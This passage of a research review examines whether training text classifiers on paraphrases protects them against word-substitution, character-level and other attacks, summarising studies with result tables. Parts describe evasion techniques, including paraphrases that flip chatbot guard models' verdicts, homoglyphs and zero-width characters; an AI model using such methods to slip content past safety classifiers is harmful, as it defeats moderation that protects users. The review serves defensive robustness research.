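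The generators differ in how they fill in a structure. SCPN copies and rewords the input using patterns learned from machine translation, while SynPG rebuilds the sentence from a bag of words. The experiments therefore test whether a classifier trained on one generator's noun-phrase fragments can handle another's. That is a real advance on the test by Iyyer and colleagues, but it does not show whether the classifier could handle new structures. The classifier would do better on these tests whether it had learned to discount word order or had merely become used to four templates.

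Training on the templates used in an attack does not guarantee protection either. Judging by the script, most of the SST-2 attack probably used templates from the training data, yet the 2022 classifiers gained only 0.3 and 2.1 points. Perhaps SCPN flips sentiment predictions mainly by changing or dropping the words that express sentiment, and training on other templates would not fix that.

Neither experiment includes a classifier trained on SCPN paraphrases, so the results show how much protection remains after switching generators but not how much is lost. A better test would attack the same classifiers with SCPN's question templates, which none of the four training templates resemble, and with a generator trained on a different corpus.

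### Whether one syntactic change teaches others

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence from a different kind of augmentation that training on one construction can help with others. It studies BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence entails another. When trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, BERT tends to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, it will conclude that "The lawyer saw the actor" entails "The actor saw the lawyer".

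Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled each original and its swapped version as a non-entailment pair. The largest augmentation set had 1,215 such pairs, compared with 297,000 in MNLI. They tested the classifiers on HANS, a set of pairs built from templates to expose classifiers that rely on word overlap. On pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.73, with no loss on MNLI. They trained 15 models for each size of augmentation set and compared them with 100 undefended models, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

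Accuracy also rose on constructions absent from the added data. It went from 0.41 to 0.89 on sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", and from 0.33 to 0.83 on relative clauses. Shuffling words at random and attaching random labels gave no improvement. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents syntactic structure after pretraining, and that a few examples teach it that the task requires using that structure.

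Passive sentences were an exception. The best classifiers reached only 0.13 on them, and those trained on passive sentences reached only 0.01. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not represent passives well enough for a small amount of extra training to work. Gains were also smaller when the second sentence was a continuous stretch of the first. So what carries over seems to depend on what the pretrained model already represents, and an older network such as Iyyer and colleagues' LSTM represents much less before training on the task.

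Unlike paraphrases, subject–object swaps change the label. Min and colleagues taught a classifier to notice word order, whereas paraphrase training teaches it to overlook changes of order, so evidence that one effect is broad does not show that the other is. The two can even conflict. SynPG's sentence about the dog chased by the cat would enter the training data as a harmless rewording of its source, but Min and colleagues trained BERT to reject such pairs. Their own gain came with a similar trade-off, since accuracy fell on HANS pairs where word overlap points to the right answer.

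### Paraphrases chosen to fool the classifier

A generator that learns which rewordings cause errors might cover more of the weak spots than random templates do. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, built such a generator and called it TPRL, for targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned the language model FLAN-T5 on about 77,000 paraphrase pairs and then trained it further with a reward for each paraphrase x̂ of a text x with label y:

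r = 0.5 · (1 − p(y | x̂)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x̂)

The first term grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. MI, the mutual implication score, is the average of two probabilities from an entailment model: that x entails x̂ and that x̂ entails x. Kassem and Saad preferred it to embedding similarity, which rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as close. They kept only paraphrases with a score of at least 0.5, added them to the training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch. Few paraphrases passed the filter, on average 359 for the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2.

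They compared TPRL with SCPN, StyleAdv (which rewrites a text in another style), and their own paraphraser before reinforcement learning. For each of the four, they measured the classifier's accuracy on that generator's paraphrases before and after training it on them.

| Classifier | SCPN attack, before | SCPN attack, after SCPN training | TPRL attack, before | TPRL attack, after TPRL training |
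|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.4% | 68.7% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| BERT-large | 70.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 95.5% | 74.0% | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.5% | 75.6% | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 74.8% | 75.0% | 34.7% | 47.8% |

TPRL training raised accuracy against TPRL by about 8 points on average, but every classifier stayed below 50%. SCPN training lowered accuracy against SCPN for four of the five classifiers, whereas Iyyer and colleagues had found the opposite with LSTMs. Part of this drop is due to failed training. After SCPN training, RoBERTa-large scored 49.91% on unaltered SST-2 sentences and 23.07% on the five-label version. Its scores were exactly the same after StyleAdv training, so it was probably giving every sentence the same label. Failed training does not explain the results for the other classifiers. Pretrained models may already handle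 most of the sentence structures SCPN produces, in which case its mislabeled paraphrases hurt accuracy more than the added variety helps.

Human judgements support the suspicion about labels. Three annotators found that 72% of TPRL's adversarial SST-2 examples kept their original sentiment, compared with 51.5% of SCPN's and 32.2% of StyleAdv's, though each sample had only 31 to 36 examples. The SCPN figure is well below the 77.1% that Iyyer and colleagues got, perhaps because a stronger classifier is harder to fool with a valid paraphrase, so a change in its prediction more often reflects a real change in meaning.

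StyleAdv had the worst labels and produced the largest gains against its own attack, between 9 and 28 points. Training on it may have taught classifiers to keep a label even when a paraphrase changes the text's meaning, or its style may be conspicuous and so easy to learn. The data are consistent with both explanations.

Kassem and Saad call their attack policy universal in the narrow sense that paraphrases optimised against one classifier can help train another. They trained DeBERTa on paraphrases that TPRL had optimised against BERT-base, and its accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences rose from 94.89% to 95.38%. Most of the classifiers improved when trained on another classifier's paraphrases. Kassem and Saad did not attack the TPRL-trained classifiers with SCPN or StyleAdv, so it is still unknown whether better-chosen paraphrases protect more widely.

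### Moderation classifiers

The closest recent test, in *Guarding the Meaning*, used guard models, which check chatbots' answers. Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos trained six of them to give consistent scores to paraphrases written by a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B. They then tested the models on four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic, and pirate talk.

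They measured the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase flips the guard model's verdict. They did this separately for answers the model had rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous or clearly safe. The table shows the unweighted average of the three rates for each model.

| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases, before | Ordinary paraphrases, after | Unseen styles, before | Unseen styles, after |
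|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 63.1% | 42.2% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 54.9% | 41.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 45.5% | 26.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 52.3% | 30.5% |

Averaged over the six models, training cut the flip rate by 59% on ordinary paraphrases and by 27% on the unseen styles, so roughly half of the relative gain carried over, though for one model none did. Pinneri and Louizos describe the robustness gains as generalising to unseen styles. That is fair for answers the models had rated unsafe, where flips became rarer in all six models. For answers rated clearly safe, flips became more common in three. Training also changes the scores that sort answers into these groups, so the groups differ before and after training.

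Low flip rates can also come from a bias towards one verdict. When Pinneri and Louizos trained the models towards the average score of each set of paraphrases, flips became rare because the scores drifted upwards and the models called nearly everything safe. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell by about 1% of its starting value. Their preferred method, which sets a more cautious target, raised accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average, so its gains are less likely to come from such a bias.

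Label validity is harder to establish in moderation than in sentiment analysis because tone can be part of what makes an answer harmful. One of their pairs sets "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" beside "They should go back to their own country". The literal content is close, but many readers would find the second more hostile, so a guard model that scores it lower is not obviously wrong. The same Qwen model checked the paraphrases, with instructions to ignore style.

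The test also probably does not involve a second generator. Pinneri and Louizos used Qwen for all their paraphrased variants, so the pirate talk most likely came from the training generator with a different prompt. They acknowledge that artefacts of Qwen's style may have leaked from training into testing, and they call for tests with other paraphrase generators and with variants written by people.

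No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a classifier of meaning (sentiment, topic or harm) on one paraphraser's output, tested it on output from an independently built one, and compared it with an undefended baseline. The Bangla grid of Ahmed and colleagues crosses several attacks but has no undefended baseline. Held-out paraphrasers are more common in work on detecting machine-written or machine-paraphrased text, such as *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) and *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026). In that work, the label depends on how a text was produced, and a paraphraser's characteristic patterns are part of the evidence.

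## Robustness to word-substitution attacks after paraphrase training

Paraphrasers change words as well as structure, so when a classifier is trained on paraphrases, its training data may already include some of the replacements a word-substitution attack would choose. Several experiments, nearly all using back-translation as the paraphraser, test whether this helps against attacks such as TextFooler and BAE.

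### The Bangla grid

The *destroR* experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, looks most like the train-by-test table. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained models on four datasets to label Bangla texts as positive, negative or neutral. BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT specialise in Bangla, MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 cover the languages of India, and XLM-RoBERTa covers about 100 languages. The datasets range from 1,957 YouTube comments to 35,266 social-media posts.

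The researchers attacked every classifier in five ways. In the paraphrase attack, a version of the language model BanglaT5 rewords each text once. The back-translation attack translates the text into English and back. Their one-hot word swap ranks words by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each is left out. It then masks the highest-ranked words and uses XLM-RoBERTa to fill the gaps, changing at most 20% of the words. The other two attacks are TextFooler and BAE.

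Before attacking each classifier, Ahmed and colleagues added adversarial examples to its training data. One regime used paraphrases, another used back-translations, and a third used examples from all the attack families. The table gives the attack success rate after this training, averaged over the 20 model-dataset combinations.

| Attack | After paraphrase training | After back-translation training | After union training |
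|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| One-hot word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The table has no row for undefended classifiers, so it cannot support the conclusion by Ahmed and colleagues that training on one attack also weakens the others. After paraphrase training, TextFooler succeeded 33.5% of the time. That would be a large improvement if it had succeeded 60% of the time against the undefended classifiers, but a loss if it had succeeded 30% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not a before-and-after comparison and state that an evaluation of undefended models is under way.

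The table has no baseline, but it can still show whether each training regime protects best against its own attack. Paraphrase training does not, because back-translation training gave a lower attack success rate for the paraphrase attack (15.4% compared with 16.4%), as well as for TextFooler, BAE and back-translation. Back-translation training leads by 2.0 points on its own attack and by 1.0 to 1.5 points on the other three, so specialisation accounts for at most one point of its lead on back-translation attacks.

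Gaps of one or two points could easily be noise, since Ahmed and colleagues trained every classifier with a single random seed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a spread of almost five points between training runs of one method on SST-2. If each Bangla classifier varied by that much independently, the difference between two averages of 20 classifiers would have a standard error of 5 × √(2/20), or about 1.6 points. Back-translation training came out ahead on four attacks, but these results are not independent because they all come from the same classifiers.

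The amount of added text may also have differed. If Ahmed and colleagues added only the rewordings that fooled a classifier, back-translation would have supplied more text, because it fools classifiers more often. The union presumably supplied the most. The union has the lowest rate in every row, tying with paraphrase training on the word swap, but that could be due to more training data as much as more variety. And if the union included TextFooler and BAE examples, its lower rates against those two attacks would show protection against attacks used in training, not transfer to new ones.

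Ahmed and colleagues also attacked a public BanglaBERT classifier that had no adversarial training. The paraphrase attack succeeded on about 13% of texts and back-translation on 14% to 18%. Both succeeded more often on average against the hardened BanglaBERT classifiers, at 16.3% and 23.4%. This is weak evidence that adversarial training made BanglaBERT less robust, because the public classifier was trained separately and faced different test texts, in one case only 72 of them. The word swap succeeded on 26% to 31% of texts against the public classifier and on almost none against the hardened ones. This comparison is also unreliable, because Ahmed and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates partly to weak replacement words.

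The choice of pretrained model mattered much more than the training regime. BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, a gap of 24 points, whereas the largest gap between regimes was 4.5 points.

To test whether paraphrase training also protects against word-substitution attacks, an experiment needs an undefended classifier attacked under the same protocol, about the same amount of added text in each training regime, and several training runs. The Bangla grid has none of these, so it does not show whether the protection transfers.

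### Back-translation against an undefended baseline

Altinisik and colleagues compared an undefended BERT with seven defended versions on IMDB and on MR, a set of short film-review excerpts. Their two "data augmentation" methods, back-translation and SSMBA, add altered texts before training. SSMBA masks some of the words and has a language model fill them in. The replacements are not chosen to fool the classifier.

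Three methods in the "input space" family train on word-substitution attacks. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T, which replaces words with near-synonyms. A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack take their replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the context. The "embedding space" methods, LDS and PGD-AT, change the numbers that represent the words and leave the text unchanged.

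Altinisik and colleagues then ran four word-substitution attacks on each classifier: TextFooler, BAE, A2T and PSO. PSO picks replacements that share basic units of meaning with the original word and searches with a swarm of candidate texts. The table gives attack success rates, and its averages cover all four attacks.

| Training | MR: TextFooler | MR: BAE | MR: average | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BAE | IMDB: average |
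|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.1% | 52.1% | 62.0% | 80.6% | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| Back-translation | 72.8% | 47.1% | 56.5% | 45.9% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
| SSMBA | 79.8% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| A2T | 77.9% | 44.1% | 56.1% | 86.5% | 65.0% | 59.5% |
| A2T-MLM | 79.7% | 45.5% | 57.2% | 65.3% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.3% | 44.0% | 56.1% | 72.8% | 57.9% | 52.6% |
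| LDS | 88.6% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 91.5% | 66.5% | 71.4% |
| PGD-AT | 87.8% | 52.9% | 60.5% | 94.7% | 61.0% | 66.2% |

On IMDB, back-translation lowered the average attack success rate by 22 points, more than any other method, including the three that trained on word substitutions. On MR it lowered the average by 5.5 points, about as much as those three did. On both datasets, accuracy on unaltered text stayed within a third of a point of the undefended model's. This is the strongest published result for transfer from paraphrase training to word-substitution attacks.

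Altinisik and colleagues nevertheless conclude that input-space training gives the best robustness. Their figures fit that conclusion only on MR, and only if back-translation and SSMBA are averaged.

The comparison between defences is not quite fair, because they probably add different amounts of text. Altinisik and colleagues made one augmented version of every training text, but ran A2T with the settings from its original paper, attacking only 20% of the training texts in each pass. They also report a single figure per table cell, with no measure of variation between training runs.

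Yoo and Qi's own experiment meets all three requirements. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, MR, SNLI and Yelp, a set of business reviews, with three random seeds each. The A2T classifiers trained for one ordinary pass over the data, then three passes with fresh adversarial examples. For comparison, Yoo and Qi trained other classifiers on English–German back-translations, with roughly the same number of new examples. They attacked 1,000 test texts per classifier. The table gives the success rate of the A2T attack.

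| Classifier and dataset | Undefended | After back-translation training | After A2T-MLM training | After A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 42.9% | 33.1% | 34.5% | 12.7% |
| BERT, MR | 20.9% | 19.2% | 18.9% | 13.2% |
| BERT, Yelp | 25.4% | 24.0% | 21.0% | 11.5% |
| BERT, SNLI | 53.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 15.6% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 34.3% | 28.9% | 19.5% | 12.4% |
| RoBERTa, MR | 18.6% | 18.3% | 17.1% | 12.1% |
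| RoBERTa, Yelp | 19.9% | 16.1% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 48.4% | 48.6% | 40.3% | 8.3% |

Against the A2T attack, training on back-translations protected BERT about as well as training on a different word-substitution attack did, apart from a three-point gap on Yelp. For RoBERTa, back-translation was the weaker of the two. Neither protected the models nearly as well as training on A2T itself.

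Yoo and Qi also ran the A2T-MLM attack on the same classifiers. Across both attacks, both models and all four datasets, back-translation lowered the attack success rate in 13 of 16 cases. The average drop over all 16 was 3.3 points. It was 7.6 points on IMDB, 3.7 on Yelp and about one each on MR and SNLI. Back-translation therefore gave a little protection against word substitution, mostly on long reviews.

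The two studies got very different results for the A2T attack on IMDB. Back-translation cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 59.5% to 36.4% in the experiment by Altinisik and colleagues, but only from 42.9% to 33.1% in Yoo and Qi's. Altinisik and colleagues added more text per pass, which might explain some of the difference. SSMBA did better than back-translation in Yoo and Qi's experiment but made almost no difference in the Altinisik experiment.

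A third experiment used back-translations without labels. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) first trained BERT to give a text and its altered version similar internal representations, and to keep those of different texts apart. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary labelled texts. In one version of the pretraining, the altered texts were back-translations. In another, they were word substitutions that an attack had chosen to push the two representations apart. The researchers also trained a separate BERT without this pretraining, with new labelled adversarial substitutions in every batch.

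All the substitution training used one attack, the Geometry Attack. The classifiers were tested against it and three others: TextFooler, BAE-R (a variant of BAE), and PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. Across four datasets and the three attacks not used in training, pretraining on back-translations lowered the attack success rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points, pretraining on word substitutions by 6.2, and adversarial training with labels by 30.1.

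The comparison is fairly clean because the two kinds of pretraining differ only in how the altered texts were made. It still doesn't show whether word substitutions had the advantage because of the kind of change they make or because Meng and colleagues chose them, unlike the back-translations, to be damaging. Ordinary fine-tuning may also have erased part of what the model learned in pretraining, so the 2.1 points are probably a low estimate for paraphrase training with labels.

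### Transfer between word-substitution attacks

Paraphrase training is unlikely to protect against substitution attacks if training on one such attack does not protect against another. Yoo and Qi tested A2T-trained classifiers against four substitution attacks not used in training: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO. A2T takes its replacements from the same kind of word embedding as TextFooler, but it ranks all the words at once by the gradient of the loss, whereas TextFooler ranks them by deleting them one at a time. BAE, PWWS and PSO each take replacements from a different source. The table gives success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

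| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 19 points on IMDB but by 2 to 5 points on the other datasets, where most of the improvement was against PSO. RoBERTa's results were similar, with falls of 9 to 22 points on IMDB. When A2T-MLM training is included, the success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons. The largest increase was for TextFooler on Yelp, whose success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.7% after BERT was trained with A2T-MLM.

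Yoo and Qi took TextFooler examples that had fooled the undefended BERT classifier on IMDB and tested them on the A2T-trained one, which classified 94% of them correctly. A fresh TextFooler attack on the A2T-trained classifier still succeeded 66% of the time.

Other researchers had less success with A2T. Altinisik and colleagues found that it raised TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 80.6% to 86.5%, where Yoo and Qi had found a fall of 19 points. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) retested A2T on MR with four attacks. Against BERT, PWWS's success rate rose from 75.4% to 79.3% and TextFooler's stayed at 84%. These results are consistent with the tiny gains that Yoo and Qi found on MR against attacks other than PSO, which *SemRoDe* did not test.

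*SemRoDe* also shows that transfer depends on how the training uses the altered texts. When Formento and colleagues added TextFooler examples to BERT's training data, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 84.0% to 86.2%. Their own method adds a penalty on the distance between the distributions of the classifier's internal representations of original and altered texts. Training this way on TextFooler examples cut TextFooler's success rate to 54.6%. Using PWWS examples instead cut it to 55.6%, and using BERT-Attack examples cut it to 53.4%, so it made little difference whether the training used TextFooler's own list of replacements.

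The four attacks that Formento and colleagues trained on all substitute words. Their penalty could also be applied to back-translations, and training on those might then protect against more kinds of attack, but the paraphrase experiments that included an undefended baseline did not use it.

The benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) also found uneven transfer. Adversarial data augmentation lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 79.6% to 58.9% on news articles, and from 88.8% to 79.5% on IMDB. BERT-Attack's success rate on IMDB fell only from 93.7% to 92.0%. The news articles, which are shorter, gained more than the IMDB reviews, so IMDB does not benefit most from every kind of augmentation.

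### The words that paraphrases change and the words that attacks change

Back-translation mostly changes words and SCPN mostly changes structure, so back-translated training texts overlap more with the output of a substitution attack than SCPN paraphrases do. If transfer depends on this overlap, training on back-translations should give some robustness to substitution attacks, and training on SCPN paraphrases should give less.

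Paraphrases overlap only partly with word-substitution attacks because the attacks target the words that most affect the prediction. Suppose that a short review's label depends on one word, and that back-translation changes one word in five, usually to the most likely synonym. With one back-translated copy per review, the decisive word stays the same in four copies out of five, and where it changes, the replacement is usually a common word. TextFooler replaces the decisive word first, so a classifier trained on average substitutions then faces the most damaging one.

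Translation systems write probable sentences, whereas a substitution attack can use odd words, such as "cutie" for "charming" in the earlier TextFooler example, so paraphrase training leaves out many of the rare words that attacks use. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* reports that data augmentation prevented up to two thirds of substitution attacks when the augmentation used only replacement words with an embedding similarity above 0.5 to the original. The paper's explanation is that the attacks look for texts unlike the classifier's training data. If so, back-translation helps to the extent that it adds unusual vocabulary to that data, and fluent translations add little.

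In the experiment by Altinisik and colleagues on IMDB, training on back-translated paraphrases cut TextFooler's success rate by 35 points but PSO's by less than 4, from 46.4% to 42.8%. The three methods that trained on word substitutions cut PSO's success rate by 11 to 16 points. PSO replaces words with others that share a unit of meaning, and these can be further apart in meaning than the synonyms a translator would choose, so PSO probably uses more replacements that back-translation never produces.

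SSMBA is harder to explain this way. It also replaces words, and its output should overlap with BAE's because both use a masked language model. Yet in the same experiment, training on SSMBA's output cut BAE's success on IMDB by only 7 points, compared with 27 for back-translation. Changing words is evidently not enough, and the number of words changed and whether the new sentence keeps its meaning may also matter. Neither experiment measured these for the training texts.

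The large gains on IMDB may be partly due to the length of its reviews. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that back-translation produces good and diverse examples more easily from long texts. IMDB reviews average 292 words, so if one word in five changes, a back-translated review contains about 58 substitutions, compared with four in a 20-word sentence. But A2T training also helped most on IMDB in Yoo and Qi's experiment, even though it generates examples differently, so long reviews may leave more room for improvement under either kind of training.

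A much stronger search by the attacker may remove most of the benefit. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained models that score texts instead of labelling them. Some rank search results, and others, called reward models, rate chatbots' answers. In one training regime, Gemma 3 language models paraphrased every text, and training penalised the squared difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer, for example by swapping words, until it outscores the good one.

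Tamber and colleagues' search tests 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates per text. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries on short film reviews. Tamber and colleagues report that weaker searches can make a model look more robust than it is. They left paraphrasing out of their combined training method because its robustness gains were limited. Their models are not classifiers and the attacker's goal is different, but the result suggests that newer, more fluent paraphrasers are not enough on their own to make a model robust.

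The prediction that paraphrase training gives little or no protection against word substitution has not been tested for SCPN or other syntactically controlled generators. The experiments that compared paraphrase-trained classifiers with an undefended baseline under word substitution used paraphrases from back-translation or, in Tamber and colleagues' case, from a general language model. Running TextFooler on the classifiers that Iyyer, Huang and their colleagues trained, and on the undefended counterparts, would settle the question with little effort.

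## Robustness to character-level attacks

A character edit can turn a word that readers still easily recognise into a string that may never have occurred in the classifier's training data, whereas a paraphrase or substituted synonym gives the classifier familiar words in a new sequence. There is therefore little reason to expect paraphrase training to help against character edits, and the most direct test so far found no benefit on misspelt text.

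### How a character edit changes the tokens

BERT's tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 common words, word parts and single characters. The network looks up an embedding for each piece and does not process the letters inside it. Most common words have a piece of their own. For any other word, the tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on.

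Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, list the tokens BERT produces when a space splits the word "fly". BERT normally reads "fly" as a single token. If an attacker types a space after the second letter, BERT reads three one-letter tokens, f, l and y, because its vocabulary has no piece for "fl". The network then doesn't use the embedding of "fly", which it learned from a great many sentences, and has to infer the word from letters that mostly stand alone in initials and rare names. If the attacker had replaced "fly" with "travel", the network would have received one common token with a related meaning.

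A homoglyph is a character from another alphabet that looks the same as the original. The Cyrillic "у", for instance, looks like the Latin "y" but has a different Unicode number. If it replaces the "y" in "fly", the word no longer matches any token containing a Latin "y". The tokenizer either makes the Cyrillic letter a separate token or, if its vocabulary lacks that letter, replaces the whole word with a marker for unknown words. The marker indicates only that a word was there.

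Paraphrase generators seldom produce misspelled words. They are trained mostly on clean text and favour probable sentences, so they are more likely to correct a misspelling than to introduce one. According to *Improving Neural Machine Translation Robustness via Data Augmentation* (2019), back-translating clean text is of limited use for noisy input because back-translation removes most kinds of noise. A classifier can therefore train on thousands of paraphrases and hardly ever encounter a common word that a misspelling has broken into fragments.

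### Back-translation tested on misspelt text

Sengupta and colleagues tested this on ATIS, a collection of requests to an airline information system. Their BERT model predicts the intent of each request, such as booking a flight, and labels each word with its role, or slot, such as the departure city. They trained one version with added paraphrases, made by translating requests into Chinese and back, and another with added machine-made misspellings.

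The tests used misspellings from a public collection of human errors in 15% of the words. They also used paraphrases, synonyms and abbreviations such as "2 NYC", all written by people, and requests converted to capitals. The table gives the percentage of correct intents and, for slots, the F1 score, which combines the share of slots found with the share of found slots that are right.

| Test text | Intent: undefended | Intent: back-translation | Intent: misspellings | Slots: undefended | Slots: back-translation | Slots: misspellings |
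|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 94.5 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| Human paraphrases | 77.8 | 91.4 | 84.1 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Human synonyms | 76.8 | 91.8 | 81.7 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 97.1 | 97.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 94.6 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 87.8 |
| All capitals | 72.2 | 70.8 | 75.4 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 50.1 |

Back-translation raised intent accuracy by 14 points on human paraphrases and 15 on synonyms, but slightly lowered it on all three character-level changes. The intent result for misspellings is weak evidence because the undefended model already got 97.4% right. Capitals are a better test because the undefended model failed on 28% of those requests, and back-translation did not reduce that share. The slot score on misspellings also had room to improve, but it fell by 0.6. The only gain on a character-level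 change was 4.6 points for slots in capitals, where the score stayed below 30.

Training on misspellings did help against other attacks, raising intent accuracy by 6 points on paraphrases and 5 on synonyms. Perhaps a classifier that sometimes can't recognize a keyword learns to use the rest of the sentence, which also helps when a synonym replaces the keyword.

Another defence tested by Sengupta and colleagues supports the tokenization account. They trained BERT on correctly spelt requests but varied how the tokenizer split the words, so that "fly" stayed whole two times in three and was broken up otherwise. Slot F1 on misspellings rose from 86.5 to 92.7, about three quarters of the gain from training on misspellings. But on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests, the method lowered performance on the original text and on every kind of noise.

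Lee, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Back-Translated Task-Adaptive Pretraining*, reached a more favourable conclusion about back-translation. They made 20 back-translations of each training text through German and continued the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa on them, training the models to fill in masked words in paraphrases. They then fine-tuned the models on the original labelled texts. They report higher accuracy than two baselines under five kinds of noise, including character swaps. But the model trained on back-translations had also had more pretraining, and it was more accurate than plain BERT on clean SST-2 sentences (92.4% against 91.0%). Its higher accuracy on noisy text may partly reflect that general advantage.

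Sengupta and colleagues also continued BERT's pretraining on text with 5% misspellings, which raised slot F1 on misspelt ATIS requests only from 86.5 to 86.8. Adding misspellings during fine-tuning raised it to 94.6. If pretraining on actual misspellings helps so little, pretraining on fluent paraphrases seems unlikely to help more. The comparison is loose, because Lee and colleagues pretrained for at least 50,000 steps and Sengupta and colleagues for 9,500.

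Both experiments used random noise, which is a much weaker attack than a search for the most damaging edit. No published experiment seems to have tested a classifier of meaning trained on paraphrases against homoglyphs or a search such as Charmer.

### Transfer between kinds of character edit

Even training on one kind of character edit often fails to protect against another. Belinkov and Bisk (2017) showed this in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, using translation systems that build each word's representation from its characters. They trained one system on text with every word's letters in random order, another on text with one keyboard typo per word, and a third on text with real human errors, then tested each on all three kinds of text. The table gives the French-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation.

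| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled letters | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three mixed | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each system trained on one kind of noise could handle that kind but did no better on the others. Training on scrambled letters lowered BLEU on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1. The system trained on a mix of all three kinds did reasonably well on each, so a single network can learn to handle them all, but only if its training data includes them.

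Training on one kind of noise helped with another when the first included the second. A system trained on fully scrambled words scored 39.5 on words with two neighbouring letters swapped, because scrambling can produce such swaps. But a system trained on swaps scored 2.7 on scrambled words.

Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 natural errors in German. A third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters. Scrambling and keyboard typos produce neither kind of error. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports better results from training on a mixture of synthetic edits, which recovered 20% (Czech) to 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural misspellings. The same mixture made no significant difference on social-media text, so synthetic edits can substitute for some real errors in training,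 but not for informal writing in general.

In the most recent test, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT to detect spam text messages, then retrained it with altered copies of 10% of the training spam. They made the copies with only two attacks, which inserted either a random letter into a word or invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. They tested the classifier on seven attacks it had not seen and compared it with a BERT trained on the full range of attacks. They trained no classifier on paraphrases, so the study bears on paraphrase training only indirectly, by showing where protection stops transferring even among small surface edits.

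The attacks altered only spam, so the table shows the share of altered spam that each classifier caught. The middle column is partly calculated from the gaps Salman and colleagues report.

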